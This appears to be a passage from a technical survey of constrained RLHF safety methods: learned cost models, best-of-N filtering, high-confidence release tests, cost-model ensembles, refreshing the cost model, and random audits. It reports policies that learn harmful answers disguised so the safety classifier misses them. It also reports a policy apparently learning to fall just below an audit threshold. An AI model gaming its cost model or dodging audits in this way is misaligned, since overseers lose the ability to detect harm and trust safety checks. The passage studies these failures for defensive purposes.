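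This is consistent with the three-response example. Lee and colleagues rewarded only safety on harmful prompts, so a disguised harmful answer earned no more than a refusal. In constrained training, such an answer can also earn a reward for helpfulness.

When Lee and colleagues turned Jev's probability into a 0-or-1 reward, missed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs, although the rise was statistically clear only for health-related prompts. This is a practical drawback of 0-or-1 costs, which would simplify the constrained theory. These figures probably overstate missed harm. When people reviewed responses that Jev had passed but the second classifier had flagged, they judged only 13% harmful, and the two reviewers often disagreed.

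Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, generated up to 256 responses per prompt, discarded those that a safety filter flagged, and kept the one with the highest learned helpfulness reward. This selection happens after training but applies the same kind of pressure. With the reward model from Safe RLHF, the share of selected responses that a separate classifier labelled unsafe rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. With a different reward model and the same filter, it fell to 6.8%. The outcome therefore depends on whether the reward model ranks the harmful responses that the filter missed above the safe ones.

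### High-confidence constraints

Another response is to demand statistical evidence that a model meets its limit before releasing it. HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, sets some prompts aside for a final test. It trains against a stricter limit, which makes passing more likely, and then scores responses to the $m$ reserved prompts. If their costs have mean $\bar c$ and standard deviation $s$, the model passes only if

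$$\bar c+\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\ \le\ \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the limit and $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ is a quantile of Student's $t$ distribution. Otherwise the algorithm returns no model. With $\bar c=-0.3$, $s=5$, $\delta=0.1$ and a limit of zero, 400 test responses give an upper bound of 0.02 and the model fails. The same averages from 1,000 responses give −0.10 and it passes.

The theorem states that the algorithm returns a model whose expected cost exceeds the limit with probability at most $\delta$. It assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is a reasonable approximation for large samples. In 30 trials with $\delta=0.1$, no returned model was unsafe. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would occur about 4% of the time.

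However, the guarantee covers only the learned cost. In the three-response example, the policy after six updates would pass the test given enough responses, even though 87% of its answers are harmful. In addition, the cost model in HC-RLHF is trained only on comparisons, without the labels that make zero a meaningful limit in Safe RLHF.

Human labels on the test responses would address both problems, as far as people can recognise the harm. For example, if people labelled 299 responses to randomly chosen prompts and found none harmful, we could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of responses are harmful.

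Even then, the test prompts have to resemble the prompts users send after release. Suppose a model responds harmfully to 0.5% of ordinary prompts and 20% of manipulative ones. If 2% of the test prompts are manipulative, the overall rate is about 0.9%, which is within a limit of 1%. If the manipulative share rises to 10% after release, the overall rate rises to about 2.5%, though the model has not changed. The HC-RLHF paper acknowledges that users may rephrase requests to evade detection and leaves handling such changes to future work.

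Another way to be cautious is to train several cost models and use the highest predicted cost. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) discusses the equivalent rule for rewards, which uses the most pessimistic score. This approach helps only where the models disagree. In tests before training, Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev confidently passed. Lee and colleagues calculate that the two would have shared about 3 misses if their errors had been independent.

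### Refreshing the cost model during training

A cost model trained once, on responses from the starting policy, may have had almost no training examples of the harm that the policy later learns. In the three-response example, a sample of 100 responses from the starting policy has a 37% chance of containing no disguised answers. After four updates, a new sample of 100 would contain about 47. If people label those responses and the cost model learns to score them correctly, three more updates with the same settings reduce the true cost to 0.044, well below the limit.

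Safe RLHF collected new data in this way over three rounds. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeated rounds reduced over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) goes further by adapting the reward model to the policy's changing internal states during training. Each change to the cost model also changes the set of policies it classifies as safe, so the convergence theorems apply only after the last change. Long training after that can lead the policy to new errors in the model.

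Occasional audits are an alternative that takes fewer resources. Wang and colleagues replaced the learned reward with the more trustworthy one for a random fraction of responses and added a penalty if the learned reward had been much too high. Auditing 20% of responses with mild penalties worked better than auditing 2% with severe ones, even though the expected penalty was the same. They also tried auditing only the responses where two reward models disagreed by more than a fixed amount. This was no more effective per audit, and slightly more responses than expected fell just below the threshold, an early sign that the policy was learning to avoid the audits.
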